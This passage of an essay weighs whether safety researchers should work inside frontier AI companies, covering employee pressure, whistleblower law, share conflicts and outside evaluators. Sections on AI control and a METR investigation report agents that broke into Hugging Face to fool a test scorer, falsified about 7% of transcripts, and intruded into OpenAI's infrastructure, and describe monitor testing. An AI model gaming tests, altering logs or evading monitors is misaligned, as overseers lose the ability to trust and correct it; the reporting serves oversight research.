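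Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, argues that outsiders cannot check any of this. No outsider saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to start. Meanwhile, the company released new products on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The blogger still believes the delay happened, because Anthropic had disclosed it in the share-sale filing of 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk.

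The date of the filing also helps to show who was responsible for the delay. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some wanted to stop training new models altogether. Her article cannot have caused the delay, because Anthropic had decided on it at least a month earlier. The arguments she described may have caused it, because they had probably been going on for some time.

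But Amodei may not have needed much persuading. He has worked on AI risk since 2016, and he was already calling publicly for a slower pace. An employee who asks him for a six-week delay is asking someone who shares her concern, so the delay is weaker evidence of what staff could get from a chief executive who disagreed. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

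Some people also think six weeks is too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier", Part 2*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. No American company has a big enough lead to slow down for that long, however hard its staff push for it.

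### Should safety researchers say publicly what they want?

Some critics of the companies want researchers inside them to go further than the July letter and say that everyone, including their own employer, should stop. They argue that when a company says "there is a lot of risk" but carries on, officials can conclude that it doesn't mean it. One critic had heard this reaction from several elected officials. The critics think officials couldn't dismiss a researcher who said "please stop all of us" for the same reason. The critic who had spoken to officials thought that if even 12 respected people at one company said this, it would change what their colleagues felt able to say. He also thought that alignment researchers who give cheerful technical interviews leave listeners with the false impression that scientists have the problem under control.

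A safety researcher at Google DeepMind doubted that a handful of employee signatures on a statement would matter. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, had already given similar warnings, while the heads of the companies had not called for a stop. He would have been shocked to see more than 50 employees sign. He also feared that if safety staff caused a public embarrassment, senior managers might come to regard them all as troublemakers and stop listening to them on the technical decisions where they do have influence. He preferred internal memos and comments in company-wide discussions, which colleagues see but journalists mostly don't.

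A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind once agreed with him but no longer does. At OpenAI, the former employee had been afraid to speak up even when he hardly cared whether he kept his job. He came to think that most people in such places copy one another's caution, so quiet influence can strengthen the taboo against speaking honestly, while a few people who do speak honestly can break it.

The July letter has since drawn more than 1,000 signatures, far above the 50 that the DeepMind researcher thought possible, but it made a much weaker request, so it does not refute him. Company heads now say far more than they did. On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to give the government power to block training or releases, and Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes compared with people. But Amodei still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and company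 heads still have not said the critics' sentence.

Some officials also doubt what the executives say. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. Rank-and-file researchers are less open to that charge than chief executives, so their statements have some value that the companies' own statements lack. But employees often own shares, and the most believable speaker would be someone who clearly loses by speaking.

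The risk of speaking out seems to depend on the employer and on what the employee reveals. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that the speed of development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", and he repeated the point when the company listed its shares. He was agreeing with his chief executive. At OpenAI, Balesni argued for an industry-wide limit and lost his job within weeks, although the company says the reason was how he handled sensitive information.

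### What employees may disclose

Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they criticised the company, or even admitted that the clause existed. Anyone who refused to sign could also lose their shares. After the news site Vox reported the terms, Altman said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed", Kahn reports. He added that OpenAI had never enforced it and would change the paperwork. Disclosure worked quickly here because the terms were easy to understand and hard to defend, and dropping them cost the company almost nothing.

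California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, also gives employees some legal protection. A developer may not punish certain employees for reporting that it has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and it may not use a contract to stop them from reporting. The Act counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response.

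These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. The protections also apply only to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act, so they don't cover an employee who goes to a newspaper.

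European law is broader in that respect. The EU whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act and can protect someone who goes public if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. Staff in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, can use a general whistleblowing law that covers dangers to health and safety. In the United States, Anthropic's listing also gave its employees the federal protections for people who report securities fraud at public companies. The easiest thing to report may be a safeguard that a company tells investors it has but does not use.

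All of these laws protect reports of a particular danger or breach better than arguments about policy. If a researcher tells a board member that her company has switched off the monitors on a dangerous test, the California Act would probably protect her. But if she tells the same person that all developers should agree never to build models whose reasoning people cannot read, she may not have described a specific danger at her own company. The Act doesn't cover conversations about the idea with researchers elsewhere.

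## What does working inside cost the person and the wider effort?

Safety-minded insiders all give something up by taking the job, even though most will never need a whistleblower law. Joe Carlsmith listed many of the costs in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), as he left a large charitable funder to help Anthropic design Claude's character. He thinks there is at least a 10% chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's entire future, and he thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He joined because he thought Anthropic might be where he could help most, though he wasn't sure.

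One reader called the essay a full justification for not working at Anthropic and found the objections Carlsmith raised much stronger than his replies. Another thought he had simply weighed them differently.

### Does safety work speed up AI?

An employee who makes AI more capable leaves everyone less time to make it safe. By 2023, 80,000 Hours had asked 22 well-informed people whether those who worry about AI should take jobs that make it more capable. Eleven replied, and their answers, published in *Anonymous advice*, differed sharply.

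One expert gave an example of why lost time matters. Suppose humanity would last five years after inventing AGI before somebody used it disastrously, and a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study but ten years with one. Researchers could solve half the problem in those five years, so they would need ten years before AGI to solve the other half. If AGI arrived after nine years, they would run out of time with 5% of the problem unsolved.

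Another expert thought that one person could hardly affect when AGI arrives. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more would add 1/6,000 to the total. If AGI were ten years away and progress depended only on the number of such researchers, the extra one would bring it forward by about 15 hours. But a fellow panelist pointed out that a few top researchers account for a large share of progress. Someone who contributed as much as 100 of those authors would bring AGI forward by about two months.

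Safety researchers can have the same effect without intending it. Remmelt Ellen argued in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024) that those at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic can be expected to do more harm than good. Methods for inspecting and aligning models also help companies build more widely useful products. A researcher who studies a dangerous ability may give colleagues the idea of building it. Ellen also thinks that safety researchers cannot catch up with the growing complexity of the systems other engineers are building, so their work does little good to offset the harm.

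Neel Nanda accepts the overlap but draws the opposite conclusion. He leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how models work internally, and he told Wiblin in July 2025 that safety work which doesn't advance capabilities a bit is probably bad safety work. Safety researchers are trying to build models that do what people want, which customers also want. For example, a model that cheats on coding tasks is a worse product as well as a warning sign. Nanda made an exception for evaluations, which reduce risk in a different way. He would judge other projects by whether they favour safety over capabilities in general.

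People who apply that test can still disagree about how much lost time matters. Suppose a project advances safety research by two months and capabilities by one. The project is worthwhile if a month of each matters equally, but it makes things worse if a lost month does three times as much harm as a month of safety research does good.

Wiblin also objected that if safety work makes a product better, the company will probably pay for it anyway. Nanda replied that companies tend to fix such problems late and in a hurry. They usually train the model on more examples of good behaviour, which often works, but he doesn't think it would work against deception. A safety team that starts early can have a better method ready. This is a good argument for working on problems that customers haven't noticed yet, but a weaker one for problems they already complain about, such as made-up answers.

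One expert consulted by 80,000 Hours offered a more specific way to choose projects. Research that makes it cheaper to train large models with a good understanding of the world probably brings AGI closer, while getting an existing model to use its knowledge as people intend adds much less to the danger. The expert advised people to avoid the first kind of research, even if it would help their careers, unless it clearly helps alignment or they can carefully limit how others use it.

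Some insiders think it would be good if their company became stronger. Carlsmith believes that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, since it can study the most advanced models, share what it learns and support sensible regulation, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* points out that this argument cannot be right for every company at once. If employees at three rival companies each believe that the world is safer if their own employer wins, at least two of them are wrong.

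### Does a safety team make the company look better than it is?

A company that looks serious about safety can more easily recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. Ellen calls this "safety-washing". It can happen even if the safety team does excellent work, because most outsiders cannot judge the work and see only that worried experts have chosen to join.

A reader of Ellen's post replied that turning down the job would change very little, because the company would hire somebody less skilled and less concerned about safety, and the safety-washing would continue almost as effectively. The reader thought it was probably good for worried people to take capabilities jobs, partly because colleagues find it easier to dismiss a safety specialist who warns of catastrophe than an engineer who does.

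Ellen was more interested in what a whole community could do. A company hires the next candidate if one researcher refuses to work there, but it will struggle to replace hundreds who refuse and explain why, and the public may notice. Both arguments can be right, because each person may do more good by joining even if together they give the companies a better reputation than they deserve.

The dispute also involved 80,000 Hours, because its job board advertised positions at these companies. Ellen complained that some of the jobs, such as IT support, had nothing to do with safety, and that many applicants would never read the warnings elsewhere on the site. The organisation removed one listing, but replied that it did not think safety research at these companies was harmful on balance, and that even a non-safety job there could be the best step for some readers.

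Carlsmith published his essay partly so that people could see how far he endorsed Anthropic. He wrote that he felt better about Anthropic than about some of its competitors, but that it had a serious chance of causing or helping to cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. This should help anyone who reads the essay, but many people will hear only that a prominent person who worries about AI risk went to work there. Some may also trust Anthropic more because it lets its staff write so frankly.

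Safety researchers cannot avoid the problem just by working elsewhere. A commenter on *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* noted that people outside the companies often do the same kinds of research, which can also speed up AI and improve the companies' image. Some also depend on industry grants.

### What can insiders say and publish?

Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed with the company on what he could write. Anthropic has to approve anything specifically about his work there. He can write freely about other subjects, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps the communications staff informally updated about what he plans to publish on AI. These terms allow him to criticise his employer's plans in public. A less well-known recruit might not think to ask for them, or might not get them.

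Carlsmith still expected some difficulties. He would learn confidential information and have less time to write, and readers would treat him differently once he worked for an AI company, which might put him off writing about some subjects. If he couldn't do roughly the public writing he wanted to, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

A reader asked Carlsmith why he had not signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. Carlsmith said he was unsure about the condition on public support and wanted to think it through. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, so working for a frontier developer does not prevent people from taking a strong public position.

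Limits on publishing research may do more damage than limits on expressing opinions. If an insider finds a better way to detect deception and a confidentiality agreement stops her from sharing it, only her company benefits. Developers do publish some research that others can use, including details of the filters that Anthropic and Google DeepMind built, but they choose what to release. Restrictive exit agreements, like those OpenAI once used, can also keep people quiet after they leave.

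Some secrecy helps, however. Two of the experts consulted by 80,000 Hours wanted capabilities research to stay private, because publishing it helps other developers move faster. Ideally a company would publish its safety methods and keep back anything that speeds up AI. Nanda's point about the overlap suggests it will often be hard to do both.

### Do colleagues change what insiders believe?

One of the same experts had noticed that people at companies building more capable AI tend to think, or come to think, that alignment will be fairly easy. The expert guessed that this was largely because they wanted to believe it and to agree with the people around them. Another expert imagined somebody who joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, makes friends with the researchers and comes to admire the systems they build. This person eventually decides that the risk is exaggerated, without hearing an argument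 that would have convinced them at the start.

These are impressions, and they could have other explanations. Optimists may be more willing to take the jobs, and some employees may learn things that justify optimism. Insiders also don't always become complacent. In November 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were alarmed about unreleased models.

Carlsmith had publicly stated many of his main views on AI before he joined, so he and others can check whether those views change. He also planned to keep talking to people who disagree with his colleagues. But he would not promise to keep his views from moving closer to his colleagues' views, since they might be right. That is reasonable, though if he becomes more optimistic, it will be hard to tell whether he has learned something or merely fitted in.

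The experts suggested precautions such as keeping friends who worry about AI and spending part of one's career outside the companies. Nanda told Wiblin that he can hold views very different from those of the people around him, but that it takes active effort. He thought people who find this at least as hard as he does probably shouldn't join a company that takes less interest in safety.

### Should safety staff refuse shares?

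Anthropic pays its employees partly in shares, and Carlsmith will receive some if he stays long enough. A reader of his essay asked why he was comfortable with that, given that he would be helping to assess Claude's character. The reader thought people in such jobs should not stand to lose huge sums if they conclude that a model is unsafe.

Suppose an employee owns $3 million in shares and recommends a six-week delay that would cut the share price by 5%. If the company agrees, she loses $150,000. The reader worried that the evidence about AI risk is usually ambiguous, and that even honourable people can talk themselves into the conclusion that suits them. The reader did not think that staff would knowingly choose money over human survival.

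An Anthropic employee who holds shares said the shares made almost no difference to their judgement. The employee often argued for measures that would cost the company money, and could not remember ever thinking about the shares while doing so. A reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee conceded that outsiders had no particular reason to be convinced, but thought staff's judgement was much more likely to be distorted by other things, including friends at work, a secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of knowing secrets.

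Another participant thought this argument was too weak, because if colleagues distort a person's judgement even more than shares do, that person should refuse the shares and also plan for the influence of colleagues.

Owning shares also affects whom an insider can persuade. People often suspect that AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business, so the public is more likely to believe a researcher who owns no shares. Inside the company, an employee with shares may be more convincing, because she can tell her colleagues that she will lose money along with them.

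Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but decided to accept the shares for now. He wanted money to give away, and he also cared about his own freedom, his family and funding his own projects. He said he might give up the shares later if his role or the situation changed.

He was also unsure what the general rule should be. If safety staff gave up their shares without compensation, they would earn far less than their colleagues, and researchers who are only somewhat interested in safety might choose capabilities work instead. A company could avoid this by paying safety staff the same total amount in cash. For people who assess models, that looks like the best of the options he discussed, since it removes most of their stake in the share price without cutting their pay. But it would not affect the executives who make the final decision and have the most shares to lose. Employees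 could also still fear losing a large salary.

### Does working for modest changes improve people's judgement?

Shlegeris (2025) believes that trying to win small concessions from AI companies makes him think more clearly. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, he contrasts "moderates" like himself, who look for cheap measures and slightly larger safety budgets, with "radicals", who campaign for drastic restrictions on AI.

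Moderates mostly have to persuade company staff, who know a lot about AI and will notice a weak argument. They make specific requests and can see whether the company acts on them. If a moderate proposes a monitor, for instance, an engineer might tell her that it would miss half of the agents' activity because the logs are incomplete, and she can then fix the design. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less and pay less attention. Shlegeris thinks addressing this audience rewards slogans and confidence over accuracy.

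Several readers objected that moderates may think more clearly only because they have chosen easier questions. One compared this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Good feedback is easier to get on the design of a monitor than on how governments should control AI, but that doesn't make the design question more important.

The feedback also comes from people who share certain assumptions. The engineer who helps the moderate improve her monitor may tell her in the same meeting that nobody will ever delay a launch for it. The company is choosing not to delay, but after enough of these meetings she may start to treat that choice as a fact about the system, like the problem with the logs. Friendship makes this more likely, since people don't like to believe that their friends are doing harm.

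A former OpenAI employee said that technical knowledge matters less for big changes, such as replacing a chief executive, which depend mainly on building alliances. People used to technical arguments may demand a level of proof that nobody can provide in time. When they hear an argument that superintelligence could cause extinction, they may find a small error in it and ignore the rest.

Moderates also have relationships to protect, which can stop them from speaking freely about the companies. Shlegeris agreed that this was a real drawback, though he thought it harmed public debate more than his own thinking, because he can still say what he believes in private, including to fairly large groups.

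His later doubts about concentrating on measures that need few resources support the objection that moderates think too narrowly. His original claim could still be true, because moderates could be right more often about the questions they do study.

Insiders should be careful about applying Shlegeris's argument to themselves. He works outside the companies, and he wrote that a job inside one "carries substantial risks for your epistemics", meaning a person's ability to form accurate beliefs. An insider gets the same informed criticism he does, but from people who also influence her salary, promotions and social life.

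### Time, stress and office politics

Insiders spend some of their time getting colleagues to agree. Nanda told Wiblin that a company with more than about 1,000 people cannot work like a single decision-maker. Different people protect different interests, and they take disagreements up the hierarchy until someone senior enough settles them. If each member of a ten-person safety team spends one day a week on this, the team loses the equivalent of two full-time researchers.

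However, the burden does not have to fall equally on everyone. According to Nanda, a few senior safety staff at Google DeepMind deal with the rest of the company, and most of the others do the research and engineering that those senior staff need. A researcher who dislikes politics can still be useful if she has a good manager. She has more reason to worry at a company where nobody senior will argue for her work.

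Nanda thought that some people could have a big effect at companies less interested in safety, but that many would have little. He would look for people who know how to get things done in an organisation and can spot opportunities for themselves. They should also be comfortable working with colleagues they disagree with on important questions, because people who find this a daily strain are more likely to burn out.

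Managers can also reassign safety staff. Ellen warned that a company under competitive pressure can make a researcher choose between doing work she never agreed to and losing her job. Long hours make it harder to reconsider whether the job still makes sense. 80,000 Hours considers this reassessment stressful in itself, because a conscientious employee has to keep checking whether her role is harmful.

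One of the anonymous experts suggested spending at least 95% of working time on doing the job well and the rest on questioning the company's decisions, because colleagues take criticism much more seriously from someone who performs well. This is sensible advice for a safety engineer, whose ordinary work also reduces risk. The choice is harder for an engineer who makes the product faster. In a 50-hour week, she would spend at least 47.5 hours on work she may consider harmful so that colleagues listen to her criticism in the remaining two and a half.

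### Higher pay and donations

People who take jobs inside AI companies usually gain financially. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay reported in late 2025 that Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year. The commenter compared this with the fifth-highest-paid employee in Open Philanthropy's tax filing, who earned about $184,000 in 2023. The commenter had treated that figure as the most Carlsmith could have earned there, but withdrew the claim because Open Philanthropy also employed many people through a separate company that does not publish such a filing.

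Insiders therefore mainly give up the work they could have done elsewhere. Suppose a researcher can earn $550,000 at a developer or $250,000 at a nonprofit. If she is happy to live on the nonprofit salary, she could join the developer and give away the other $300,000. Ignoring tax and overheads, that would pay another researcher's salary at the nonprofit, with $50,000 left over. But her donation will not replace her if the nonprofit already has money and cannot find anybody with her skills.

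Shares can make the donations much larger. According to one Anthropic employee, the company adds $3 for every $1 that relatively early employees donate, on up to half of their shares. For later employees, it adds $1 for every $1, on up to a quarter. The table shows what this would mean for two employees who each have $4 million in shares and donate as much as the company will match.

| | Early employee | Later employee |
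|---|---|---|
| Employee's donation | $2 million | $1 million |
| Company's contribution | $6 million | $1 million |
| Total for charity | $8 million | $2 million |
| Shares the employee keeps | $2 million | $3 million |

The employee who described the scheme had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity and expected to donate most of the rest. Another participant was disappointed that nobody seemed to have done anything interesting with the money from an earlier employee share sale. The employee replied that some very substantial plans were under way but still largely confidential, and that many colleagues had used the money to buy more shares so they could give more later. Anyone who expects a catastrophe soon has good reason to object to that delay, because the donations may arrive too late to help.

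Pledging shares to charity also removes only part of the conflict of interest. If the share price falls by 10% before the early employee's donation and the company's contribution are paid out, she loses $200,000 on the shares she keeps, but her charities could lose $800,000. Someone who hopes to fund safety research with that money has an unselfish reason to want the company to do well, and may find that motive easier to excuse than greed.

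The wider effort can also suffer if too many of its best people work in one place. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic may already employ too large a share of the people who worry about AI. These employees may come to think alike, people elsewhere may become reluctant to criticise the company, and nonprofits, governments and other developers may go without staff they need more. He joined anyway because he thought Anthropic was a notably better place for his work, and accepted that he was adding to the problem.

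## What can the same people do from outside?

Beth Barnes worked on safety and forecasting at OpenAI for three years and left in the summer of 2022. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she thought a neutral organisation should develop tests for dangerous AI. She had also been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, and expected to be more comfortable and more effective pressing for safety from outside. She founded METR, the nonprofit that later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. By October 2026, six METR employees had desks at Anthropic and access to its internal systems.

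People who leave a frontier developer, or never join one, can still influence it through research, evaluation, work in government, or policy and public argument.

### How outside work reaches a developer's decisions

Independent researchers can study any question they like, including ones that no company would pay for. But they don't control the model or its launch, so their findings affect either one only if somebody inside the company adopts them.

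Evaluators are closer to the decision to release a model, because companies cite their results when they do so. They also test safeguards. In a March 2026 exercise, METR attacked the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, according to the list of partnerships on METR's *Featured Research* page. The engineers who built a monitor may be slower to see its weaknesses than an outsider, who has no pride invested in it.

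An evaluator can also check a company's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about the dangers of AI that automates AI research. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about how people used its model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how the questions were framed.

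METR was less critical of the next report, but still disagreed with part of it. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought they had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An employee could have said the same in a meeting, but the public would probably not have heard it.

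Government institutes also test models before release. In *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said it had given early versions of its o3 model to the American and British institutes, which tested them for dangerous abilities such as hacking. A worrying result does not automatically stop a release. The US government has no general power to block one, so Amodei asked Congress in November 2026 to create that power.

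Legal pressure can bind a company more firmly than a test result. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to approve OpenAI's conversion into a new kind of corporation, and they obtained 20 concessions in return, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the restructuring. The concession the campaign considers most important requires the new corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity when they make decisions about safety and security. OpenAI cannot drop that duty as easily as it can rewrite its own policies, but outsiders will rarely see whether the directors honour it.

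Shah, who leads safety research at Google DeepMind, thinks governance may need people more than technical research does. He told Wiblin that AI should speed up safety research about as much as capabilities research, provided companies are willing to devote the compute to it. Governance takes different skills, and he doubts that people in the field will want to use AI to work faster. If he had to change careers, one of his top two choices would be working out how to speed up governance.

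### What Google DeepMind took from Redwood

Redwood's research on AI control, which Shah considers the most useful outside work for Google DeepMind, helped the company evaluate the monitoring it already planned. Redwood's first AI control paper compared several ways of supervising a model that might be working against its developers, measuring how safe each was and how much useful work the model could still do. Suppose one method stops 95% of attempted sabotage but reduces the model's useful work by 20%, while another stops 90% and reduces it by 2%. A company in a hurry will probably reject the first, and without the measurements it might not learn that the second is nearly as safe.

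Shah said the paper had influenced his thinking about control quite a lot. He also thought that, in the medium term, Google DeepMind would probably rely on this kind of argument to show that Gemini is safe from misalignment, at least when the company's own staff use the model. If so, a small nonprofit will have shaped a frontier developer's argument that its main model is safe. This is one senior employee's forecast, and he did not say how far his colleagues shared it.

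The research measured drawbacks as well as benefits, which suited a company with many other requirements to meet. It also reached the right readers. Wiblin's interviews with Shlegeris and Greenblatt about control attracted less attention than he had hoped, but he noticed that people in the industry kept referring back to them. Research like this can affect a company without becoming widely known, as long as the few people who design the company's safeguards have read it.

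### Six days inside OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack briefly gave outsiders much closer access. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked at OpenAI's offices with Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. They had only two days on site at first, and OpenAI invited them back twice, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. They spent six days there altogether and took no payment from the company.

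OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts of its agents' work. Its staff also answered their questions and collected data for them during an unusually busy period. Wijk and colleagues thought the exercise set an excellent precedent.

OpenAI's report described agents that broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to a test. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. This matters for safeguards because hiding the answers better would not have removed that motive.

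The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, by making a different command appear in place of the one they had run. All the falsification the investigators found was small in scale. But a team that relies on reading agents' logs overnight, as Shlegeris's ten employees might, needs to know that agents can alter those logs.

The investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July. They did not cover earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's response, so they could not say whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner or made adequate repairs. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking it was not part of their task.

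OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from what they published. They stated that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

Their biggest practical difficulty was the amount of material, since the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. To read everything in six eight-hour days, each of the three investigators would have had to get through about eight a minute. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, while warning that these have significantly worse judgement than human researchers. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details. The main findings rest on many transcripts and are probably sound, but the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

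METR has since also asked for outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in an incident and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The investigation also depended on an insider, Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. OpenAI fired him in October. He said a manager told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he wrote in a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

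OpenAI says it found a breach of trust beyond what Korbak and his two dismissed colleagues described in their public letter, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Even if that is true, OpenAI has not said publicly what they did, so the next employee who works with outside investigators may share less than she is allowed to.

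### What outsiders lack

Outsiders have far less compute. If ten insiders at OpenAI got the 0.3% of the company's compute that Shah considers realistic, they would have about $150 million worth a year. A nonprofit with a $20 million budget would have only 13% as much, even if it spent everything on compute and nothing on staff. METR declines payment from developers but accepts free access to their models, so it still depends partly on the companies it assesses.

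They also see new models late. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected examples of how long companies gave outside testers:

- METR had two weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.
- SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had eight days with early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026.
- The UK's AI Security Institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before Anthropic launched it in September 2025.

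If an evaluation takes four days to run and two to interpret, an outside team with a week before launch can do it only once and has no time to investigate a puzzling result. Insiders can start months earlier and can study models that the company uses internally but never releases.

Outside evaluators who get access to a company's models usually have to accept conditions on publishing. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI let METR read the model's raw chain of thought and try a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails. But METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the results.

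Outsiders can also campaign for the wrong measure. Shah's example was an idea popular two or three years before he spoke to Wiblin, that developers should add plenty of alignment research to a model's training text so that the model would get better at helping with such research.

By December 2025, Shah thought opinion had nearly reversed. Such text might teach a model to act like the malicious AIs it describes, or tell it how its developers planned to catch it. If campaigners had won a binding promise to include the text, they would now be trying to undo it. Shah therefore distrusts firm commitments and would prefer that experts have continuing oversight of the companies. An insider can make the same mistake but can usually change the plan more easily.

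### Have the companies let evaluators in?

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly an employee's access. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. That access would remove many of the disadvantages of being an outsider, while the evaluators would still work for somebody else.

By December, Anthropic had largely kept the promise for one organisation, METR. Six METR evaluators have company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can insist that METR remove certain narrow kinds of information. METR can object in public without revealing what it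 removed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio is reviewing a chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluations, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Some evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody who evaluates a developer should have other significant business with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

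A separate METR study shows how much a company can still withhold. METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had most informed them, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

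Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which he said that explaining what drove the speedup would help other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable, but it also suits a company with trade secrets to protect. Readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see. Even so, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the study led to calls for new regulation.

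OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro reports that the company offered them some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. The work is narrower than Altman's promise suggested.

| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | It can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved |
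| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers one training run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the pilot does not give Transluce access comparable to an employee's. The pilot was due to start in early December and last six weeks. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

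Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four can read OpenAI's Slack messages. Staff conversations would help evaluators find problems they had not thought to ask about. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of organisations but pointed out that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

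OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It has agreed to plan a longer assessment with Transluce for early 2027. The four agreements improve on a few days with a model before launch, but by December 2026 OpenAI had not given anyone the access that Altman promised.

The rules also limit what an insider can do with a concern. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But it can tell the public when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

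Transluce can also bypass OpenAI's managers. It will send its complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version, to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and it can take complaints about its access there too. If a manager doesn't pass on an employee's warning, the board might still learn of the problem from Transluce, provided the problem falls within the pilot's narrow subject.

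### What happened to people who left

Several prominent safety staff have explained publicly why they left a frontier developer.

| Person | Job and departure | Stated reason | Next work | Visible effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
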